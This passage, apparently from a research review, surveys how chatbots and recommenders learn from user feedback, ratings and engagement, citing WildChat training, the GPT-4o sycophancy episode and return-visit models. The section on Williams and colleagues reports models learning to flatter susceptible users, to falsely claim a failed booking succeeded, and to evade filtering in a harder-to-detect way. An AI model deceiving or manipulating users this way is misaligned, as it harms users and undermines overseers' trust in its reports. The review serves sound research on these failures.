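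Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats between members of the public and older OpenAI models. They did this once with conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback, and once with conversations chosen at random:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
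|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent, and most depend on choosing conversations that contain feedback. A smaller Qwen model gained eight points on general requests and lost about one on maths and coding. The method also adapted models to individual tastes, such as a preference for short, casual answers, within a few hundred messages. But other language models simulated the users in that experiment, and real people may express their tastes less consistently.

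The method treats a complaint as a guide to the answer the user should have received. If the chatbot correctly says that a museum is closed on Mondays and a user insists that it's open, a model shown that objection before answering may be more inclined to agree with the user. Training would then teach the chatbot to give the wrong answer even without seeing the objection. Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish honest feedback from a user's attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

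### Why the results conflict

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reported less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many users were testing chatbots, and WildChat, where more users had everyday tasks. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised a chatbot for going along with a request it should have refused, so a model trained on praise could learn to comply with such requests.

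They also used KTO to train two models on approvals and complaints. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by researchers, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users:

| Model | Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | none | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | WildChat | 6.15 | 24.3 |
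| Mistral 7B | none | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Mistral 7B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | WildChat | 5.08 | 11.7 |

These results conflict less with the 2024 study than they seem to. Mistral, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also used, improved again. Vicuna, which had already been trained to chat, did not improve on short questions and got worse on hard ones. Labels of approval and complaint may therefore help mainly by teaching a model not yet trained to chat what a conversation looks like, which developers can also do in other ways.

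Liu and colleagues then tried using the content of the complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two sets of new answers to requests that had led to complaints, one with the complaint in view and one from the original request alone. They trained Vicuna on each set. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench (6.86 against 6.38) but lower on WildBench (23.4 against 28.0) when trained on the answers written with the complaint in view. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

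A reward model also compared the two sets of new answers directly, using LMSYS-Chat-1M. It scored the answers informed by the complaint higher in only 19% of comparisons when given just the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint. These results reflect a weakness in the test as much as in the feedback. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a reward model given only the first message has no basis for scoring the vegan recipe higher.

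Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that automatic judges also miss real corrections. They had a model introduce errors into good answers to 500 difficult requests. For example, one error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the flawed answers, with or without feedback explaining how to fix them. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints, after filtering out those that reflected only one user's taste or circumstances. These are the shares of problems that the models fixed:

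| Model | Planted errors, without and with feedback | Real complaints, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% and 96% | 70% and 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% and 78% | 26% and 53% |

Even telling the model only that something was wrong helped a little. But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared revisions made with and without feedback, it often failed to prefer the one that had fixed the problem. Among the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash could fix only with feedback, the judge picked the corrected answer 55% of the time. For real complaints, it did so 34% of the time. The researchers found that revisions made without feedback changed the style more, which seems to have influenced the judge's choices.

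The planted errors are good evidence that an automatic judge can overlook a correction, but the figures for real complaints are much weaker evidence. A revision counted as a success if another model judged that it addressed the complaint. This favors a model that has read the complaint, even if the complaint was mistaken. Human checkers also agreed only slightly with these verdicts (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

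This bias also can't easily explain all of Liu and colleagues' results, because the same GPT-4 judge found losses on WildBench but gains on MT-Bench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 paper also tested only revision, so it does not show that training on feedback works. The best evidence for training comes from Buening and colleagues, who improved models that could already chat. *IEvoAgent* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains, using a system that estimates how users are likely to react to each kind of answer. None of these results shows whether the users who complained would have been happier. A more direct test would be to show those users both answers and ask which they prefer.

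### Rewarding longer conversations

A company can also train a chatbot to keep people talking, without examining what they say. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a 2023 paper, describes reward models built for this purpose. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept a message without asking the chatbot to try again, and a third whether both would happen. The chatbot chose messages that scored highly. The researchers gave different users different versions for thirty days and checked how many kept coming back.

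*Blending Is All You Need* (2024) goes further and measures quality by time, on the grounds that good conversations hold people's attention for longer. A user counts as engaged at a given moment if they interact with the chatbot shortly before or after it. The engagement score is the share of users in a group who are engaged, and researchers compare it between chatbots. The paper cautions that retention, or how many users come back, may not match what matters, but time spent has the same weakness.

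A user may want a long conversation with a chatbot meant as entertainment, but a traveller planning a trip is better served by a plan that takes two messages than by an equally good one that takes twenty. As with feeds, the time users spend does not show whether it was worth spending. Chatbots can also prolong a visit in ways feeds cannot, by asking a question, expressing affection or objecting when the user says goodbye.

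### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-known failure of training on user reactions came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

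OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If $w$ is the weight on users' ratings, the flattering answer gets the higher reward when

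$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \quad \text{so when} \quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Below that weight, training favours the honest answer, and the ratings may still help in other ways. A small increase in the weight can change which answer training favours.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

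Thumbs-up ratings and choices between answers are stated judgments, so this was not just a failure of implicit signals. Both kinds of evidence favoured the update because they recorded how people felt about an answer soon after reading it. The testers' doubts were also stated judgments, but the testers had spent a long time with the model and were asking whether it behaved as it should. When someone gives a judgment, and what question they are answering, can matter more than whether the signal is stated or implicit.

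It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used memory, and the company thinks the combination of changes may have caused the problem.

### Ratings before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about which conversations people rate highly. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, studied chats that could be disempowering, meaning they might leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or having acted against their values. For example, a user might ask whether their partner is manipulative, and the chatbot confidently says yes and writes a breakup message for them to send.

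Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Users usually asked the chatbot what to do or who was right, and seldom questioned the answer, rather than resisting pressure from it.

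The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment. But ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that was not their own. Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

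This comparison partly guarantees its apparent result, that users approve in the moment and regret it later. The researchers often identified the second group by its expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. They also compared different conversations, rather than the same person's ratings before and after. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them.

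False beliefs were an exception. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still rated their conversations above average. This is a serious problem with using regret to judge other signals, because someone who never discovers the mistake will not regret it, and waiting longer before asking them may not help.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, or reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial requests that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the preference model choose among the answers. The share of disempowering answers among those it chose changed little when it had more to choose from. The preference model therefore neither favoured such answers, as users apparently did, nor selected against them. The program that classified the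 answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

### When the system can change the reaction

Most methods for learning from behaviour assume that people's reactions depend on values the system cannot affect. But a chatbot can get more approval either by giving better answers or by changing what the user believes or wants, and training rewards both in the same way.

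In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a model's answers and trained the model on them. The model had already been through ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds it learned to tell users what they wanted to hear, even when this would harm them. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

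The harmful behaviour appeared even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward it. The model learned to recognise those users from what they said about themselves, and it behaved normally with everyone else. To illustrate why training leads to this, suppose that among the susceptible 2%, 20% approve of honest advice and 90% approve of flattery, while among other users the figures are 80% and 10%. Training for approval then favours flattering the susceptible users and giving everyone else honest advice.

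| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Flatters everyone | 11.6% |
| Advises everyone honestly | 78.8% |
| Flatters only the susceptible users | 80.2% |

Flattering only the susceptible users gets the most approval, so training will favour it if the model can tell who they are. A company that looked at average approval would see a small improvement. Standard tests may miss the problem too. In the experiments, the model that targeted 2% of users did about as well as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

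Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data, which made little difference in some tasks. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task, instead of telling the lie, the chatbot began talking users out of making the booking, which was harder to detect.

These experiments show what training on approval can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens. The users were language models, and the researchers chose tasks in which they expected harmful behaviour and designed the ratings to reward it. They describe one of the tasks as unrealistic. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. But the same problem could arise wherever a few users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users. Personalisation makes them easier to recognise, because a chatbot that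 remembers a user's tastes will also remember what wins their approval.

A chatbot can influence reading time and return visits in the same way. If it is trained on return visits, it could increase them by being useful or by encouraging users to depend on it. Paid raters are harder to influence because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

### What developers have said about engagement

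In its first public explanation of the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to change how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and to give users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over behaviour problems even if user metrics looked good. It did not say it would stop training on ratings, and it described thumbs-down data as often useful. These statements date from 2025, and its practice may have changed since.

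Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a core part of the problem is the gap between how users see these conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards. It said that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because users often invite the chatbot to decide for them. It also noted that its safeguards mostly examined single exchanges, so they could miss patterns that develop over weeks. Sharma and colleagues recommend training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users occasionally. These are research proposals, not commitments about how Anthropic will train its models.

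Both companies want to give more weight to how people feel later, which should help with messages that users soon regret, but the result depends on how they measure those feelings. If a company treats continued use as a sign of long-term satisfaction, it will reward dependence as well as usefulness. If it asks users directly, it will learn what they regret but miss any false beliefs they are still happy to hold.

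## Methods that combine behaviour with stated judgments

Direct answers are usually closer to what a developer wants to know than behaviour, which is often misleading. But direct answers are scarce and behaviour is plentiful, so a system that has both must decide how much weight to give each.

Suppose an assistant is estimating how much a traveller values short layovers, on some numerical scale. If it averages $n$ observations whose random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the estimate is

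$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

Variance measures how much single observations scatter. Bias is how far off the average would be even with unlimited data. Suppose the traveller's stated judgments have no bias and a variance of 1, while their clicks have a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 4:

| Evidence | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 5 judgments | 0.20 |
| 25 judgments | 0.04 |
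| 10,000 clicks | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 clicks | 0.09 |
| 25 judgments (weight 0.69) and 10,000 clicks (weight 0.31) | 0.028 |

With only five judgments, the assistant would do better to use the clicks. With 25, the judgments are better, and a million clicks are hardly more use than ten thousand because the bias remains. A mixture is better than either. The best weight for the clicks is the judgments' share of the total error:

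$$w = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.09} \approx 0.31$$

The mixture's error is then $0.31^2 \times 0.09 + 0.69^2 \times 0.04 \approx 0.028$. If the assistant instead averaged all 10,025 observations equally, the judgments would have only 0.25% of the weight and the error would return to 0.09.

To choose these weights, the assistant needs to know roughly how large the bias is. If the real bias were 0.6, the same mixture would have an error of 0.053, which is larger than the error from ignoring the clicks. The traveller's own 25 judgments give only a rough idea of the bias, because the gap between them and the clicks has a standard error of about 0.2.

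Surveying thousands of other people would measure the average bias in clicks precisely. If everyone's clicks were 0.3 too high, the assistant could subtract 0.3 and the corrected clicks would be an excellent guide. But if clicks were 0.3 too high for half the people and 0.3 too low for the other half, the average bias would be zero, and subtracting it would correct nobody's estimate.

The judgments may be biased too. If the traveller's answers are also 0.3 too high, every mixture is 0.3 too high. If they are 0.3 too low, the two biases partly cancel. The data show only the gap between the two averages. A gap of 0.6 could mean that the clicks are 0.3 too high and the answers 0.3 too low, or that the answers are right and the clicks are 0.6 too high. No gap could mean that both are right or that both have the same bias.

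Real platforms have even fewer answers per click than this example. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The survey question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", appears on about 0.5% of video views. Fewer than 2% of users who see it click on it, so the company gets at most one answer for every 10,000 views.

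To keep the behavioural data from outweighing the survey answers, the researchers gave the ranking model a small set of parameters trained only on those answers. Another part of the training moves the main ranking towards the order implied by the survey answers. In a seven-day randomised test, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part of the service and 0.5% in another, and watch time rose by 0.6% and 0.5% respectively.

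Since satisfaction and watch time rose together, the test does not show what the method does when they conflict. The researchers also defended the survey by showing that satisfied users watched and interacted more than usual. That is a weak check on a survey meant to catch cases where behaviour misleads.

### Anchoring clicks to a rare complaint

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses one rare but explicit signal, called an anchor, to infer what more common signals mean. The anchor was the "See less often" button on notifications that Twitter sent to recommend tweets. The researchers assumed that nobody pressed it for a tweet they valued.

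A simplified example shows how the anchor works. Suppose users value half of the tweets, and that among tweets they don't value, pressing the button has nothing to do with clicking. The click rate on tweets where users press the button is then the same as the click rate on all unwanted tweets. If users click on 30% of tweets overall and on 20% of those where they press the button, they must click on 40% of the ones they value. A click therefore raises the probability that a user values the tweet from 50% to 67%.

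But people often open a tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it. Suppose this raises the click rate on the tweets they complain about to 40%. The same arithmetic then implies that users click on only 20% of the tweets they value, so a click seems to be evidence that they do not value the tweet.

Milli and colleagues had this problem when they fitted their model to three days of Twitter data. They solved it by adding a direct link from clicking and opening to pressing the button. The model then gave these probabilities that a user valued a tweet:

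| What the user did | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Stayed for more than 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

The full method requires three assumptions about the anchor. Pressing the button must depend on value, whatever else the user did. Pressing it must not lead to any of the other recorded behaviours. Once someone has pressed it, knowing whether they clicked first must not add any information about value. The researchers also needed a rough estimate of how often people click on tweets they value, which they got by assuming that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random. That assumption is very unlikely to be exactly true.

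The researchers tested the model by checking whether its probabilities looked sensible. They did not report engagement because they were trying to measure something else. They suggested comparing the model's results with survey answers, but did not report a comparison. The sensible results are weak evidence for the model because the researchers had revised it when its first results looked wrong. The 93% for replies is also doubtful, since many replies are angry.

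The choice of anchor matters most. People press "See less often" when a tweet annoys them enough to complain. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip but later regrets the time spent on it may never press it, so the model would count the gossip as valuable. The researchers rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as a positive anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations.

### The inversion problem

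Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that developers should infer the state of mind behind a behaviour instead of just predicting the behaviour. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what to order by tracking what its owner eats. The owner loves Doritos but wants to eat fewer, so keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones. More data would improve its predictions of how many Doritos the owner will eat, but would not show that the owner chose small bags in order to eat less.

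Stated judgments can need the same treatment. A developer may train a system on radiologists' diagnoses, but some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. A system trained to predict their diagnoses will learn these errors too. To recover the radiologists' expertise, the developer would need to record how long each radiologist had been working before each diagnosis and model the effect of fatigue.

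Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two ways to start. The first is to ask a small sample of people what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. If a survey found that 50-year-olds regret eating Doritos and teenage athletes don't, the pantry could stock fewer for the 50-year-olds. In similar work, Chang and colleagues fitted gaze and mouse movements to ratings, and Khambatta and colleagues matched articles to people's ideal preferences. The method assumes that the relation between answers and behaviour is stable and that people in the same group resemble each other. A 50-year-old who doesn't regret eating Doritos would get fewer than they want.

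The second is to compare behaviours that need different amounts of thought. If people click on a kind of post far more than they comment on it, the clicks may be automatic, and the platform should be more careful about what it infers from them. But even comments are not fully deliberate. Suppose users favour their own group by 6 percentage points in clicks and 4 in comments. With enough thought, the bias might fall to zero, or it might level off at 3 points. No behaviour in the data is deliberate enough to show which, so the platform needs a psychological theory to estimate how much bias would remain.

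*The Inversion Problem* presents an argument with examples, and says that formal methods combining good psychology with machine learning do not yet exist. Inverse reinforcement learning already infers values from behaviour, and the reward-rational formula of Jeon and colleagues extends it to many kinds of signal. But these methods often model human psychology as little more than random error.

Language models offer a less formal approach. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what someone does on a computer, groups observations that seem to share a motive, and then groups those motives into broader ones. For example, it might connect a student's use of AI for homework with a crowded calendar and a search for research jobs, and infer that the student wants to learn but has taken on too much. An assistant could then set aside time for study instead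 of just finishing the homework.

Raters judged these inferences much deeper than those of an earlier system (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3), though their average accuracy score was lower (1.30 against 1.72). In a separate trial, 12 people let the system watch their computers for at least four days and then rated actions it could take for them. They thought actions guided by the inferred motives served their underlying needs better and were just as immediately useful.

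The method depends on people recognising their real motives when they see them described. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give some reason to doubt that they can, and people in the choice-blindness studies readily defended choices they had not made. A flattering explanation such as "love of learning" may be especially easy to accept. A stronger test would also show people plausible motives inferred from someone else's computer, to check whether they rejected them.

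A system can also consider several explanations for the same behaviour. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* that considering multiple hypotheses was essential for predicting users' personalities accurately from their browsing. The smart pantry could likewise allow that its user may love Doritos or may be trying to eat fewer, and wait before ordering the large bag.

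### Return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose learning what users value from when they come back, instead of from what they do during a visit. They assume that tempting content brings people back soon but the effect quickly fades, while useful content keeps bringing them back for longer. The rate at which a user returns is

$$\lambda = \mu + \sum_{\text{past visits}} \left( \alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 s} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 s} \right)$$

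Here $\mu$ is the user's basic rate of visiting and $s$ is the time since each past visit. The tempting content in that visit determines $\alpha_1$, the useful content determines $\alpha_2$, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. The researchers' simulations used $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. If both values of $\alpha$ are 0.25, one visit adds this much to the rate of return:

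| Time since the visit | Effect of temptation | Effect of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

Early returns therefore mostly reflect temptation, and later ones mostly reflect usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data on visits will separate the two effects as long as they fade at different speeds. They assume, for example, that the content a user sees does not depend on when the user visited before, which is hard to reconcile with a feed that keeps adapting to its users.

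The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, and the researchers assume the slow one is usefulness. But a gambling habit could also bring someone back for months, and the method would then recommend more gambling. The researchers say they do not model long-term addiction.

The researchers tested the method only on data simulated from their own model. It recovered what the simulated users valued, and its recommendations were about twice as useful as engagement-based ones even when temptation and usefulness conflicted only slightly. When the effects of temptation and usefulness faded at the same speed, the method could not separate what users valued from what tempted them. Some tests used about a million visits by a single user, which would take 280 years at ten visits a day. A real platform would have to pool data from similar users, as the researchers suggest, and the method would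 then provide less information about each user.

Evidence from real services is mixed. When Facebook restricted its notifications to relevant ones, people spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they spent more than a comparison group, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). This fits the idea that short-term use can mislead, but time spent after a year is still a measure of engagement. Pinterest's *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports an experiment with 24 million users that increased retention, but it doesn't show that people were glad to return.

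Return visits are also related to session length. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. This may be because heavy users both stay longer and return sooner. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found a correlation of 0.15 between the sentiment in developers' messages to a coding tool and whether they returned to it, so sentiment accounts for about 2% of the variation in returns. Developers may keep using a tool that frustrates them because it is the best one available.

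### Showing people what the system has inferred

A platform can also show users the interests it has inferred and let them correct the list. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this on Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes interests, such as "painting" or "reality TV", from a user's recent activity. The system looks for events in the user's history that support each interest, then displays some of them. Users can remove interests or add their own, and these edits override anything the system infers later.

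In a review by 393 users, about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests were accurate. The reasons people gave for rejecting the others show what behaviour had failed to reveal:

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| They had viewed the content without being interested | 41% |
| The interest had passed | 29% |
| They had no personal interest | 21% |
| Other | 9% |

The 88.5% may be too high, because people tend to agree with plausible descriptions of themselves. Including some of another user's interests in the list would show how often this happens. Even an accurate list of interests would not show which ones a person wants to indulge, since someone may like reality TV and still want to see less of it.

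Corrections are useful only if the feed responds to them. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. In a randomised experiment, removing the parts of the system that act on these additions reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. The additions therefore made a large difference, although many of the matching videos would have appeared without them. Removing an interest did not always keep it out of the feed. In another experiment, removed interests reappeared 11.8% less often with a stronger filter than with the existing one.

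People liked 11.55% of the videos they had asked for, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but skipped them slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. Perhaps people ask for things they think they ought to watch. The videos may also have matched their requests less well, since an AI judge found that about 13% were off topic. Guo and colleagues did not randomly assign the videos, so we cannot tell from these figures why the reactions differed. If Meta ranked the requested videos by viewing time, it would partly undo the edits.

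### When to ask instead of averaging

Stated interests and behaviour disagree too often for a system to ask about every difference. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared them for 698 news readers. The category a reader clicked on most was among their stated interests 77% of the time. But the average overlap between their stated categories and the ones they read most was only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical lists.

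Some disagreements are noise. In the layover example, a gap of 0.3 between the clicks and 25 judgments is only one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 100 judgments, the same gap would be about three times its standard error and much harder to dismiss as chance.

If behaviour and stated judgments still differ, averaging them makes sense when both are imperfect measurements of the same preference, but it can fail badly when they reflect different aims. Suppose someone asks an assistant for vegetarian recipes but keeps opening recipes for steak. They may be trying to give up meat, or they may love steak and be expecting a vegetarian guest. A recipe with half the usual amount of meat would be wrong in both cases, and the assistant could probably find out which is true by asking one question.

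Whether to interrupt someone also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, $e$ the probability that the person's answer would be wrong, $L$ the cost of a mistake and $c$ the cost of the interruption. If the assistant would follow the answer, it should ask when

$$(p - e)L > c$$

Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of booking the wrong flight, the traveller's answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a mistake costs \$100. The question is worth \$20, which should easily justify interrupting the traveller. If the mistake is instead a dull video that wastes ten cents' worth of someone's time, with the same probabilities, the question is worth two cents. The assistant should therefore ask about large disagreements mainly before actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

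The question's wording affects $e$. People are often wrong about why they chose something, so "Do you want more videos like this?" is safer than "Why did you watch this?" Timing also matters, because the night-shift worker may give different answers at noon and midnight.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested how much asking people about a specific film improves on a recommender's predictions. MovieLens, a film-rating site, asked its members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. For 551 of these predictions, the member rated the film at least a day later. Members' predictions correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's recommender and 0.54–0.59 for stronger ones that the researchers trained. Adding a member's prediction to all the automatic ones reduced the squared error by 26%. Members' earlier predictions about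 other films did not provide the same benefit, so a system should ask about the specific item in question.

The recommenders had learned mainly from ratings, so this comparison did not test statements against clicks. The members' predictions were also compared with their own ratings, and they might have wanted the two to be consistent. To check for this, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years earlier but now said they had not seen. The members' predictions for these films still correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which the predictions could not have influenced, although some members may have half-remembered the films.

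Members ignored 98.8% of the site's three million prompts, so a platform has to choose its questions carefully. The recommenders that the researchers trained ranked a member's unseen films about as well as the member did, though the site's own recommender did clearly worse. The trained recommenders also did at least as well as members on those old films, which many other people had rated. In such cases, a platform with a good enough recommender doesn't need to ask its users.
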